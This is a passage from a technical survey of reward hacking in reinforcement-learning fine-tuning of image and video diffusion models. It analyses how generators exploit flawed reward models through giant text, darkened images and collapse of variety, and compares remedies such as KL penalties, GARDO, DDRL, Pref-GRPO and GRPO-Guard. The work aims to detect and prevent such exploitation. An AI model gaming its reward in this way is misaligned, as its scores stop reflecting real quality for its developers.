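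The proof does not depend on the training algorithm or the accuracy of the reward. Maximizing even a perfect measure of how much a user likes a single picture would produce the same picture every time. The proof also explains why Clark and colleagues could not prevent collapse by randomly switching off parts of the aesthetic predictor, since the predictor averaged over the random choices is still a fixed score with a highest point.

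The proof assumes that the generator can represent any distribution, while a real network can represent only some. In practice, this limit gives little protection. Jena and colleagues saw severe loss of variety even when they trained only LoRA weights, a small set of numbers added to a frozen network. The proof also describes the result of perfect optimization, which real training may never reach.

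The third assumption is that the reward has a single peak. If several images tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is optimal, including a varied one. Content rewards allow such ties, since many different pictures of a cup above a racket score exactly 1.0. Bhatnagar still measured a loss of variety under the GenEval reward, so the theorem cannot fully explain the loss.

Much of the dispute comes from how "reward hacking" is defined. Jena and colleagues use the term for a model that produces only a very small set of images. They prove that this happens, but not that the remaining images are bad. A generator ends up with giant lettering, or a number written above some turtles, only if the reward scores a worse picture above a better one, which is the kind of deficiency that Clark and colleagues had in mind. A reward that scored every individual image correctly would prevent these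 errors but not the repetition.

### Mixing the original model back in

The remedy from Jena and colleagues, annealed importance guidance (AIG), leaves training alone and changes how the finished model generates pictures. At every denoising step it averages the predictions of the original model and the reward-trained one:

$$f_{\text{AIG}}(x_t,t) = \gamma(t)\,f_{\text{base}}(x_t,t) + \big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\,f_\theta(x_t,t), \qquad \gamma(t) = 1-\left(\frac{T-t}{T}\right)^{p}$$

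Generation starts at $t = T$, where $\gamma$ is 1 and the original model has all the weight, and ends at $t = 0$, where the trained model has all of it. With $p = 2$, the original model still has 75% of the weight halfway through and 19% when a tenth of the steps remain.

In the early steps, the image is still mostly noise and can turn into many different compositions, while the last steps only add detail. AIG's schedule therefore takes the composition from the original model, whose images are varied, and the detail from the trained model, whose images score well.

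Jena and colleagues tested AIG on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, each trained with DRaFT on PickScore and on HPSv2. They compared it with a KL penalty during training and with scaling down the LoRA weights afterwards. To measure variety, they generated 50 images for each of 40 prompts. AIG gave the best combinations of reward and variety for the models trained on PickScore, with a smaller lead for those trained on HPSv2. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people compared sets of nine images and preferred AIG to plain DRaFT for both variety and quality, and the images matched the prompt no less well. The study did not include models with a KL penalty, so it shows only that AIG beats unrestricted training.

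AIG assumes that every composition from the original model has a high-scoring picture close by. Jena and colleagues acknowledge that this usually holds for changes of style but may not for counts and positions. If the original model has already laid out three giraffes, the trained model takes over too late to add a fourth. As expected, AIG did not improve the match with the prompt much. It also keeps some faults of the trained model. On prompts for photos, its pictures looked more like cartoons than those from a model with scaled-down weights and matched the prompt slightly less well.

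### The optimum under a KL penalty

The more common remedy changes the objective during training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution $p$ has moved from the reference model's distribution $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

Training then maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence. To find the optimum, define a new distribution in which every image keeps its original probability times a factor that depends on its reward:

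$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for $r(x)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[r(x)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $p$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the optimum.

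The penalty prevents the collapse that Jena and colleagues derived. Two images with the same reward keep their original ratio of probabilities, and an image with a lower reward becomes rarer but does not disappear.

Protection against exploits depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose that one in a thousand of the original model's pictures contains an exploit that adds 1 to the reward, and that all other pictures score the same. The exploit's share of the output at the optimum is

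$$\frac{0.001\,e^{1/\beta}}{0.999 + 0.001\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

| $\beta$ | Exploit's share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

Lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.1 turns the exploit from a minor problem into the dominant behavior. The change is abrupt because $\beta$ appears in an exponent.

The formula contains nothing about quality, so it holds back real improvements in the same way. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, write the optimum as a ratio between two images:

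$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_1)-r(x_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose that 10% of the original model's pictures have a real improvement that, like the exploit, adds 1 to the reward. These pictures stay 100 times as common as the exploit at every $\beta$. If the exploit adds 1.5 instead, the improved pictures are still 37 times as common at $\beta = 0.5$, but the exploit is more common at $\beta = 0.1$. So the penalty works best when exploits are rare in the original model and do not score much higher than good pictures.

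### A penalty on steps instead of pictures

Nobody can compute this divergence directly for a diffusion model, because the probability of a finished image is intractable. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, an early method that combined reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, replaced it with an upper bound:

$$\text{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0)\big) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\Big[\text{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\big)\Big]$$

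Each term on the right is easy to compute because both models draw the next step from Gaussians with the same variance. The divergence is then the squared distance between their means divided by twice that variance. In Flow-GRPO, the same calculation gives a weighted squared difference between the two models' velocities.

Fan and colleagues' method, DPOK, penalizes drift from the original model because a model that learns only from a reward model may overfit to it and lose some of its original ability. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward as the reward model and found that DPOK generally produced better images and closer prompt matches than supervised fine-tuning. This comparison supports the method as a whole but does not show how much the penalty contributed.

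*PRDP* (2024) also has a KL term, and its experiments show more clearly what can happen without one. They used the LAION predictor and the same 45 animal names as Black and colleagues. After long training, DDPO without a penalty ignored the prompts and produced similar images for all of them, while the PRDP model still drew the requested animals. The two algorithms differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with the formula. The original model rarely draws the same picture for "cat" and "dog", so drawing the same picture for both incurs a large penalty on at least one of the prompts.

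Because the bound covers every step, the penalty can be positive even when the distribution of pictures has not changed. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* that the penalty restricts how the model samples and affects the distribution of pictures only indirectly. For example, a model that merely swapped which starting noise leads to which picture would incur the penalty while still producing the same distribution of pictures.

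Jena and colleagues object that the penalty treats all steps alike, although variety depends mostly on the early ones. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, also treat early steps differently, but for almost the opposite reason. They consider early steps to have little influence on the final sample, so they multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$, where $t$ counts down during sampling and this $\gamma$ is a constant of at most 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward has a weight of only 0.006 at step 50, while the KL term keeps its full weight. Both methods therefore hold the early steps closer to the original model.

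Finding a good weight for the penalty takes a lot of compute, and developers cannot simply copy one from another model. Jena and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 50, and each run took 32 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. A weight of 10 worked well for SDXL but caused Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has a similar design, to break down. Stable Diffusion 1.4 did best at 0.1.

### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

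Liu and colleagues provide the clearest test because they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, with and without the penalty. They set $\beta$ to 0.04 for GenEval and text rendering and to 0.01 for PickScore. These values are not comparable with those in the example above, because GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation. They measured the score used as the reward on test prompts for the same task, and the other scores on DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts.

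| Training reward | KL penalty | Training score | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward | LAION aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 | 5.39 |
| GenEval (original 0.63) | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 | 4.93 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 | 5.25 |
| Text (original 0.59) | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 | 5.13 |
| Text | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 | 5.32 |
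| PickScore (original 21.72) | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 | 6.15 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 | 5.92 |

On the two content rewards, the penalty prevented most of the damage and barely lowered the final score. GenEval training lowered the image-quality rating from DeQA by 1.3 points without the penalty but by only 0.06 with it, and ImageReward rose above the original model's level when the penalty was used. The models trained with and without the penalty both reached 0.95 on GenEval, so learning to count and position objects did not require the damage.

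When trained on PickScore without the penalty, the model converged to a single style, and different starting noise led to nearly identical pictures. Training looks harmless in the table because none of the scores there measure this loss of variety. Liu and colleagues show in sample pictures that the penalty kept the variety, but they did not measure it.

The penalty also made training slower, and Liu and colleagues report that hacking still occurred for certain prompts. Even a heavy penalty did not protect Ideogram-4 in Ban and colleagues' runs. *iADD* (2026) compared its own penalty-free method with a DPOK-style penalty. The penalty reduced exploitation of the reward, but the penalty-free method reached a higher reward at the same diversity and a higher diversity at the same reward.

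### Early stopping

A developer could also train without a penalty and stop before the pictures get worse. Black and colleagues left the penalty out of DDPO and repeated an earlier suggestion that using one may be equivalent to early stopping in practice. If so, every penalized model would match the unpenalized model at some point in its training, in both reward and quality.

Liu and colleagues conclude from their training curves that penalizing departure from the original model is not equivalent to stopping training early. The penalized runs gained reward more slowly but eventually reached nearly the same level with image quality intact. The unpenalized runs had lost quality by the time they reached that level, so stopping them early enough to preserve quality would have meant accepting a lower reward.

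A plausible explanation for the difference is that an early checkpoint contains whatever the model learned fastest. If plain backgrounds are easier to learn than correct positions, the backgrounds will become plain before the positions are right. A penalized model can train much longer, and if plain backgrounds add little reward and were rare in the original model, they stay rare. This is conjecture, and Liu and colleagues tested one model with one well-tuned weight per reward. Black and colleagues used an older model and other rewards, so the suggestion they repeated may still have been reasonable for their runs.

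Early stopping works only if training produces a good model before a bad one. In Ban and colleagues' preference-only runs, even the best of five checkpoints did not clearly improve on the original model. Early stopping also requires a reliable sign of reward hacking. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, suggest monitoring the ordinary denoising loss, which takes little compute. In their work on video generators, most outputs were hacked once a checkpoint's loss had risen by more than 10%. They also suspect hacking when the reward climbs steeply or its standard deviation drops sharply, but they do not yet consider any of these signs reliable.

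### Penalizing only the suspicious pictures

A uniform penalty holds back good pictures along with exploits. In GARDO, He and colleagues apply it only to the pictures whose reward looks untrustworthy. They compute how often a picture beats the others in its batch on the training reward, then subtract its average win rate on two other reward models, the LAION predictor and ImageReward:

$$U(x) = w\big(r(x)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[w\big(r_{\text{LAION}}(x)\big) + w\big(r_{\text{ImageReward}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

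Suppose a picture with giant letters scores higher than 95% of its batch on the text reward but higher than only 10% and 20% on the other two rewards. Its uncertainty is the text figure minus the average of the other two, $0.95 - 0.15 = 0.80$. A picture that scores higher than 95%, 90% and 80% of its batch has an uncertainty of only 0.10. Penalizing roughly the tenth of pictures with the highest uncertainty was enough in the experiments.

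The second change is to update the reference model during training. As the generator improves, a fixed reference becomes a poor guide, and the penalty for diverging from it holds back further learning. To avoid this, He and colleagues replace the reference with a copy of the current model whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after a set number of steps. They also multiply each positive advantage by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbor in the group, which favors good pictures that differ from the rest.

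They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps on GenEval and 600 on text. HPSv3 is a later preference reward in the HPSv2 series. Diversity is the average distance between images generated from the same prompt. The runs with an ordinary penalty used $\beta = 0.01$ and did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, a change covered in the next section.

| Training reward | Method | Training score | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
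|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | – | – | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| GenEval | No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
| GenEval | Ordinary penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GenEval | GARDO, no diversity factor | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
| GenEval | GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |
| Text | No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 21.82 | 18.15 |
| Text | Ordinary penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 21.32 |
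| Text | GARDO, no diversity factor | 0.91 | 9.22 | 22.41 | 19.89 |
| Text | GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 21.60 |

GARDO learned about as fast as training without a penalty and did much less damage, but some trade-off remained. After training on GenEval, its HPSv3 and PickScore scores were slightly below the original model's, while training with the ordinary penalty raised both. Liu and colleagues also eventually reached a GenEval score of 0.95 with an ordinary penalty, so GARDO's main advantage may be speed.

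He and colleagues also report the LAION and ImageReward scores as "unseen" measures, but GARDO uses both to decide which images to penalize. HPSv3 and PickScore are better evidence. The diversity figure is less independent, because training also rewards distance between images.

A uniform penalty can limit how much a model improves, as a counting test shows. He and colleagues trained models on prompts for one to nine objects, then tested them on prompts for ten, which the original model drew correctly 1% of the time. After 2,000 steps, the rate was 9% with a uniform penalty of 0.04, 27% with 0.01, 28% with no penalty and 38% with GARDO. The two models with uniform penalties also trailed the others on the counts they had trained on, so more training might have narrowed the difference.

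Replacing the reference model weakens the long-run guarantee. If training reached the optimum before every replacement, $k$ rounds would multiply the original probabilities by $e^{kr/\beta}$, equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by $k$. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.5$, the exploit's share would be 0.7% after the first round and 96% after the fifth. Real runs do not reach the optimum each time, but the distance from the original model no longer has a fixed limit. GARDO's safety over a long run therefore depends on whether the two extra reward models detect the exploit. Hong and colleagues' test suggests they would not reliably detect malformed bodies.

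### Anchoring the model to data

Ye and colleagues criticize the KL penalty for a different reason, which is that it becomes unreliable during training. The penalty is computed on noisy images that the new model produces. As these drift away from the images the reference model was trained on, the reference model's predictions become unreliable, and so does the penalty. In one of their video runs with a large penalty weight of 0.1, the divergence stayed level from the middle of training onward, but unrealistic noise textures still appeared.

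This run is weaker evidence than it seems, because a divergence can level off without being small. In the earlier example, the exploit's rise from 0.1% to 96% of the output corresponds to a divergence of only 6.4. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.64, which is less than the 0.96 gain in reward. The divergence would then level off with the exploit in place, even with a perfect reference model.

Their method, data-regularized diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL), reverses the divergence and computes it on a fixed set of images. These can be real images or ones that the original model generated before training. The objective is

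$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[-e^{-(r(x)-Z)/\beta}\right] - \text{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p), \qquad Z = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[e^{r(x)/\beta}\right]$$

Here $Z$ is a kind of average reward. Setting the derivative with respect to $p(x)$ to zero gives

$$-e^{-(r(x)-Z)/\beta} + \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p(x)} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p(x) = p_{\text{data}}(x)\,e^{(r(x)-Z)/\beta}$$

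$Z$ is defined so that these probabilities sum to one. The optimum has the same form as before, with the data in place of the reference model. Ordinary diffusion training also minimizes the divergence from the data, so the penalty amounts to continuing that training alongside the reward updates.

In practice, Ye and colleagues drop the exponential and use the ordinary group-relative advantage, divided by $\beta$. The theorem then no longer applies, and the result can be very different. With a plain reward and the reversed divergence, the exploit in the example takes up about $1-\beta$ of the output, or 50% at $\beta = 0.5$ instead of 0.7%. Giving half of the output to an exploit halves the probability of every image in the data, which adds a penalty of $\log 2$, about 0.69, however strange the exploit is. The penalty for dropping a whole type of image is unlimited. By this calculation, the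 practical version should protect variety well but be less effective at keeping out new artefacts. This is only a rough guide, because group normalization changes the rewards and a model cannot learn an exploit that never appears in its samples.

Most of the evidence comes from video, but one experiment used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the text reward and images from the original model as data. DanceGRPO is another adaptation of GRPO, used here without a KL penalty. The last column gives each method's share of votes minus DDRL's share.

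| Method | Text score | PickScore | ImageReward | Votes relative to DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.566 | 0.865 | 1.13 | – |
| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | 0.837 | 0.80 | −53.0 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.845 | 0.855 | 1.03 | −22.1 |
| DDRL | 0.823 | 0.865 | 1.14 | 0 |

The two rival methods simplified the scenes and used large, central captions, much as in Wang and colleagues' runs. DDRL kept the original style, but its text score was about 0.02 lower. A comparison at equal text scores would be fairer, because much of the loss in image quality can come with the last few points of text score. People also did not vote between DDRL and the original model, so the experiment does not show that they liked the pictures better after training.

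In the video experiments, fifteen researchers cast about 9,600 votes and preferred DDRL to the original model and to both rivals in all eight settings. Early stopping seems to have helped the rivals a good deal. After 256 training iterations, voters preferred the original model's videos to the rivals' videos, so Ye and colleagues halved the training for the main comparison. In seven of the eight settings, DDRL then beat DanceGRPO by a smaller margin than it beat the original model. This suggests, though only indirectly, that DanceGRPO had become better than the original model in most cases, even without a KL penalty.

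The experiments used about a million H100 GPU-hours, more than 15% of them for tuning the competing methods. The method itself is not especially resource-intensive. It does not need a reference model in memory, and a version that computes the data loss once per picture needs about half as many network evaluations as Flow-GRPO. That version reached a similar reward on text-to-video generation but a lower one on image-to-video generation, 0.143 against 0.180.

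### Rewarding variety directly

These penalties all leave the reward as a score for single pictures, whereas Passaro and colleagues add a term that depends on the whole distribution. One version, DFR-DS, lowers each picture's reward in proportion to its average similarity to the others in its group, as measured by DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgments of visual similarity. Another, DFR-MMD, compares the generated pictures with the original model's in the compressed space where the generator works. Both versions add their term to the usual advantage and keep an ordinary velocity penalty for stability.

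The optimum again has the exponential form, but with an effective reward that depends on the optimum itself:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)+\lambda\,r_{\mathcal{R}}(x;p^*)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $r_{\mathcal{R}}$ is the new term and $\lambda$ is its weight. With this term, Jena and colleagues' argument no longer applies directly, because moving probability from image B to image A no longer brings the same gain every time. As A becomes more common, it becomes more similar to the rest of the group and receives less reward. If $\lambda$ is large enough, a varied output can be optimal even without a KL penalty.

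Passaro and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against RAM with a tuned velocity penalty. Like DiffusionNFT, RAM trains on noised copies of generated pictures. DFR-DS reached a text score of 0.96 with 17% more diversity and 1% more training time. DFR-MMD reached 0.95 on GenEval with 9% more diversity and 7% more training time. The second diversity gain is smaller but more convincing, because DFR-MMD does not train on a diversity score. Neither version corrects a reward that scores a bad picture above a good one. If giant letters raise the text score, the new term encourages more varied pictures but does not by itself make the letters smaller.

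## Faults in the update rule and their corrections

A KL penalty limits how far the generator moves in total, but other parts of the algorithm determine which pictures it moves toward and how strongly. Several research groups trace reward hacking to errors in these parts, and three of them each call a different error a root cause.

### Small differences that count as large ones

Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a group with clear differences in quality can get the same advantages as a group with almost none:

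| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.816 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |
| 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 | 3.02 | 0.00816 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |

The pictures in the first group range from bad to decent on a 1-to-5 scale such as UnifiedReward's. The second group has three pictures that another scorer might well rank in a different order, yet training updates the model equally strongly in both cases.

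*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that the gradient for a prompt contains the factor $1/\sigma_r$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's reward scores, so the algorithm magnifies differences most where the scores are closest. The paper calls this an illusory advantage.

Suppose that, within a group of images, real quality has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the reward's scale and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.02. The advantages then have a correlation of 0.995 with real quality. If the images are so alike that the standard deviation of real quality is only 0.005, the correlation falls to 0.24, but the advantages are as large as before.

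Random errors alone would probably waste training more than corrupt it, because they favor different styles in different groups. A consistent bias is more dangerous. If a reward model scores dark images 0.01 higher, this hardly matters when images differ by whole points, but when images score nearly the same, it determines which ones get positive advantages across many prompts.

When Wang, Li and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO using UnifiedReward, the images grew unnaturally dark while the score kept rising. With HPSv2, the images became oversaturated, and quality collapsed at around step 160. Training may have failed sooner with HPSv2 because its scores were more tightly clustered, but a comparison of two reward models cannot establish this.

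### Win rates instead of scores

Pref-GRPO replaces the score with a win rate. A vision-language model, UnifiedReward-Think, compares every two images in a group of $G$ and picks the better one. The reward for image $i$ is the share of comparisons that it wins:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} \mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j)$$

An image that beats five of the other seven in a group of eight gets 0.71.

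Wang, Li and colleagues argue that win rates spread between 0 and 1, so the group's standard deviation is no longer tiny. But Pref-GRPO still divides by it, which cancels the benefit. If the comparisons rank the three near-equal images above in the same order as their scores, the win rates are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the advantages are again −1.22, 0 and +1.22.

Win rates limit the influence of outliers. If one image in a group of eight scores far above seven near-equal ones, its advantage computed from the raw scores is about 2.65. Computed from win rates, it is 1.53, provided the comparisons rank the images without ties or contradictions. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the comparison model may also judge two similar images more reliably side by side than a scorer judges them separately.

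An extra run helps separate these effects by keeping UnifiedReward's scores but converting them into win rates before computing advantages. The same paper introduces UniGenBench, which has 600 prompts and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check up to five specific points in each picture.

| Reward used to train FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | PickScore | ImageReward | LAION aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 61.30 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
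| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores as win rates | 64.32 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO beat training on UnifiedReward scores by 5.84 points on UniGenBench. Converting the same scores to win rates gained only 0.70 of those points. Most of the improvement came with the comparison model, so the benchmark gains look more like the effect of a better reward than of relative comparison. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the main stabilizing factor because the run with converted scores produced much less dark images, and they may be right about the darkness.

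The three quality scores rose in every run, including those that Wang, Li and colleagues describe as hacked, so the evidence of hacking is the sample pictures and, for HPSv2, the lower UniGenBench score. People checked Gemini's verdicts on 400 items and agreed with 83% of them, but they did not compare the trained models' pictures.

The method also remained effective when Wang, Li and colleagues flipped 10% of the comparisons at random, scoring 67.92 on UniGenBench. Random flips tend to cancel out, though, so a comparison model that consistently preferred darker pictures would be a harder test. The extra computation is moderate. The time spent on rewards per training step rose from 3 to 7 seconds with eight images per group, and from 5 to 22 seconds with sixteen.

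### Giving large differences more weight

Another correction keeps the scores and removes the division. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, compute each reward's distance from the group mean, $\Delta r$, and raise it to a power above one:

$$A = \text{sign}(\Delta r)\,|\Delta r|^{1+\gamma}$$

They then divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps updates at a reasonable size without making every group equal. In the example above, the best image scores 1 above the mean in the first group and 0.01 above it in the second. Without the division, the first group's best image would count 100 times as much as the second's. With $\gamma = 1$, it counts 10,000 times as much.

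The formula comes from changing the penalty for moving away from the current model $p$. For a small change $\delta$ in an image's probability, the KL divergence grows roughly in proportion to $\delta^2/p$. Maximizing $A\delta - \delta^2/(2\eta p)$, where $A$ is the image's advantage and $\eta$ sets the step size, gives $\delta = \eta p A$, so the best update is proportional to the advantage. Sun and colleagues divide the penalty by $|A|^\gamma$, which reduces it for images with large advantages. The best update then becomes $\eta p\,\text{sign}(A)|A|^{1+\gamma}$.

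Super-linear shaping helps if small advantages are mostly noise and large ones mostly real, as its derivation assumes. But some exploits bring large gains, such as the large, level lettering that scored twice as high as correct but slanted text. The shaping would reinforce such a gain more strongly than a linear rule would.

Sun and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on a mix of CLIP's text-image similarity and a later version of HPSv2, and compared their method with DanceGRPO. DanceGRPO lowered the GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.54, while super-linear shaping kept it at 0.67. On UniGenBench++, an extension of UniGenBench, the results depended on the length of the prompts:

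| Model | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 61.08 | 69.22 |
| DanceGRPO | 60.64 | 65.72 |
| Super-linear shaping | 62.60 | 68.32 |

On long prompts, the trained model was still slightly worse than the original, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the short prompts in their training data. Its GenEval score for counting also fell, from 0.74 to 0.64. The comparison with DanceGRPO changes both the division and the exponent, so it does not show how much the exponent adds.

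Removing the division by the standard deviation also changes the strength of any KL penalty relative to the reward. If a group's standard deviation is 0.3, the division multiplies the rewards by about 3.3, so a penalty weight of 0.01 without the division is as strong as one of 0.033 with it. The GARDO experiments used undivided advantages and a weight of 0.01 for the ordinary penalty, which may therefore have been about as strong as Flow-GRPO's setting of 0.04.

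### Clipping that never limits the upward push

Clipping should stop updates from making a high-scoring image more likely once the probability ratio of a denoising step exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, and from making a low-scoring image less likely once the ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that no ratios exceeded the upper limit in Flow-GRPO, so clipping did not restrain updates toward high-scoring images.

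The reason lies in the Gaussian formula for a denoising step. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the old model's predicted centre minus the new model's, and $\epsilon$ the noise that the sampler drew. The logarithm of the ratio is

$$\log\rho_t = -\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2|\Delta t|} - \frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{\sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}}$$

The first term is always negative, while the second is equally likely to be positive or negative. Moving the centre in any direction takes it away from where the old model's samples cluster, so most of those samples become less probable.

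The size of the effect depends on $s = \lVert\Delta\mu\rVert / (\sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|})$, the distance moved in units of the step's noise. The share of ratios above 1 is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $s/2$, which is 31% for $s = 1 $ and 0.6% for $s = 5$. Images have so many dimensions that small shifts in each add up to a large $s$. If a compressed image consists of 65,536 numbers and the centre for each moves by 0.02 noise units, $s$ is 5.1.

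The shift also varies between steps. Late steps add little noise, so the same movement of the centre produces a much larger $s$. In Flow-GRPO, the final step was the only one where many ratios fell below the lower limit. Clipping therefore restrained some of the updates away from bad pictures, but none of the updates toward good ones.

GRPO-Guard removes the negative term and rescales what is left:

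$$\log\hat\rho_t = \sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\left(\log\rho_t + \frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2|\Delta t|}\right) = -\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon$$

Ratios above and below 1 are now equally common, and one clipping range works for every step. GRPO-Guard also balances the gradients, which differed by a factor of about 20 between steps in Flow-GRPO. It divides each step's loss by the step's length, which reduces the factor to about 2.5.

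Wang, Liang and colleagues trained two generators without a KL penalty. The held-out score below is the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, each relative to the original model, which scores 1.00.

| Generator and baseline | Reward | Training score, baseline | Training score, GRPO-Guard | Held-out, baseline | Held-out, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
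| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | Text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | Text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

Training scores were nearly equal in these comparisons, so GRPO-Guard's advantage was not merely a result of learning less. It prevented almost all the measured damage in three of the four runs on content rewards. In the fourth, which trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval and was the longest at 1,860 steps, it prevented less than a third. Clipping does not limit how far the model moves in total, so a correction to clipping may well lose its effect over time.

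In the PickScore runs, the held-out average rose for both Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard and differed little between them. In the sample pictures, however, Flow-GRPO produced people with nearly identical faces and distorted proportions from different starting noise, while GRPO-Guard kept the faces varied. In comparisons of 100 pairs on the content rewards, human raters clearly preferred GRPO-Guard's image quality to the baselines', but they did not compare it with the original models'.

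A further experiment tested the parts separately on the text reward. Removing the negative term alone slowed the fall in held-out scores considerably, and equalizing the spread across steps slowed it further. The step weights from TempFlow-GRPO, another variant of Flow-GRPO, made the training score rise faster but caused hacking much earlier. In the main comparison, GRPO-Guard also used a lower learning rate than the baselines, by two-thirds on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and one-third on FLUX.1-dev, so smaller updates could explain part of the benefit.

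### Updates that leave the range of plausible images

*Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of image pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected image, and does not score new images during training. Its experiments therefore do not test policy-gradient methods such as Flow-GRPO.

The method they examine, FlowDPO, adds noise to both images in a pair and measures how well the model predicts their velocities. Let $e_w$ be the new model's squared error on the preferred image minus the original model's, and $e_l$ the same difference for the rejected image. Training minimizes

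$$\log\left(1 + e^{\beta(e_w - e_l)}\right)$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the model's error on the preferred image, $e_w$, and its error on the rejected image, $e_l$. The loss drops if $e_w$ falls by 0.4 and $e_l$ stays the same. It drops by the same amount if $e_w$ rises by 0.1 and $e_l$ rises by 0.5. In the second case the model predicts both images worse, and the loss doesn't specify what it should generate instead.

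Han and colleagues describe the result geometrically. They treat the pictures that the original model can make as a surface $\mathcal{M}_0$ inside the much larger space of all possible arrays of pixels. Let $F(\theta, x_1)$ be the picture that weights $\theta$ produce from starting noise $x_1$, and $\theta_0$ the original weights. One training step on a loss $\mathcal{L}$ moves this picture a little. The picture leaves the surface if part of the movement is perpendicular to it:

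$$\Pi_N\, D_\theta F(\theta_0, x_1)\big[\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_0)\big] \neq 0$$

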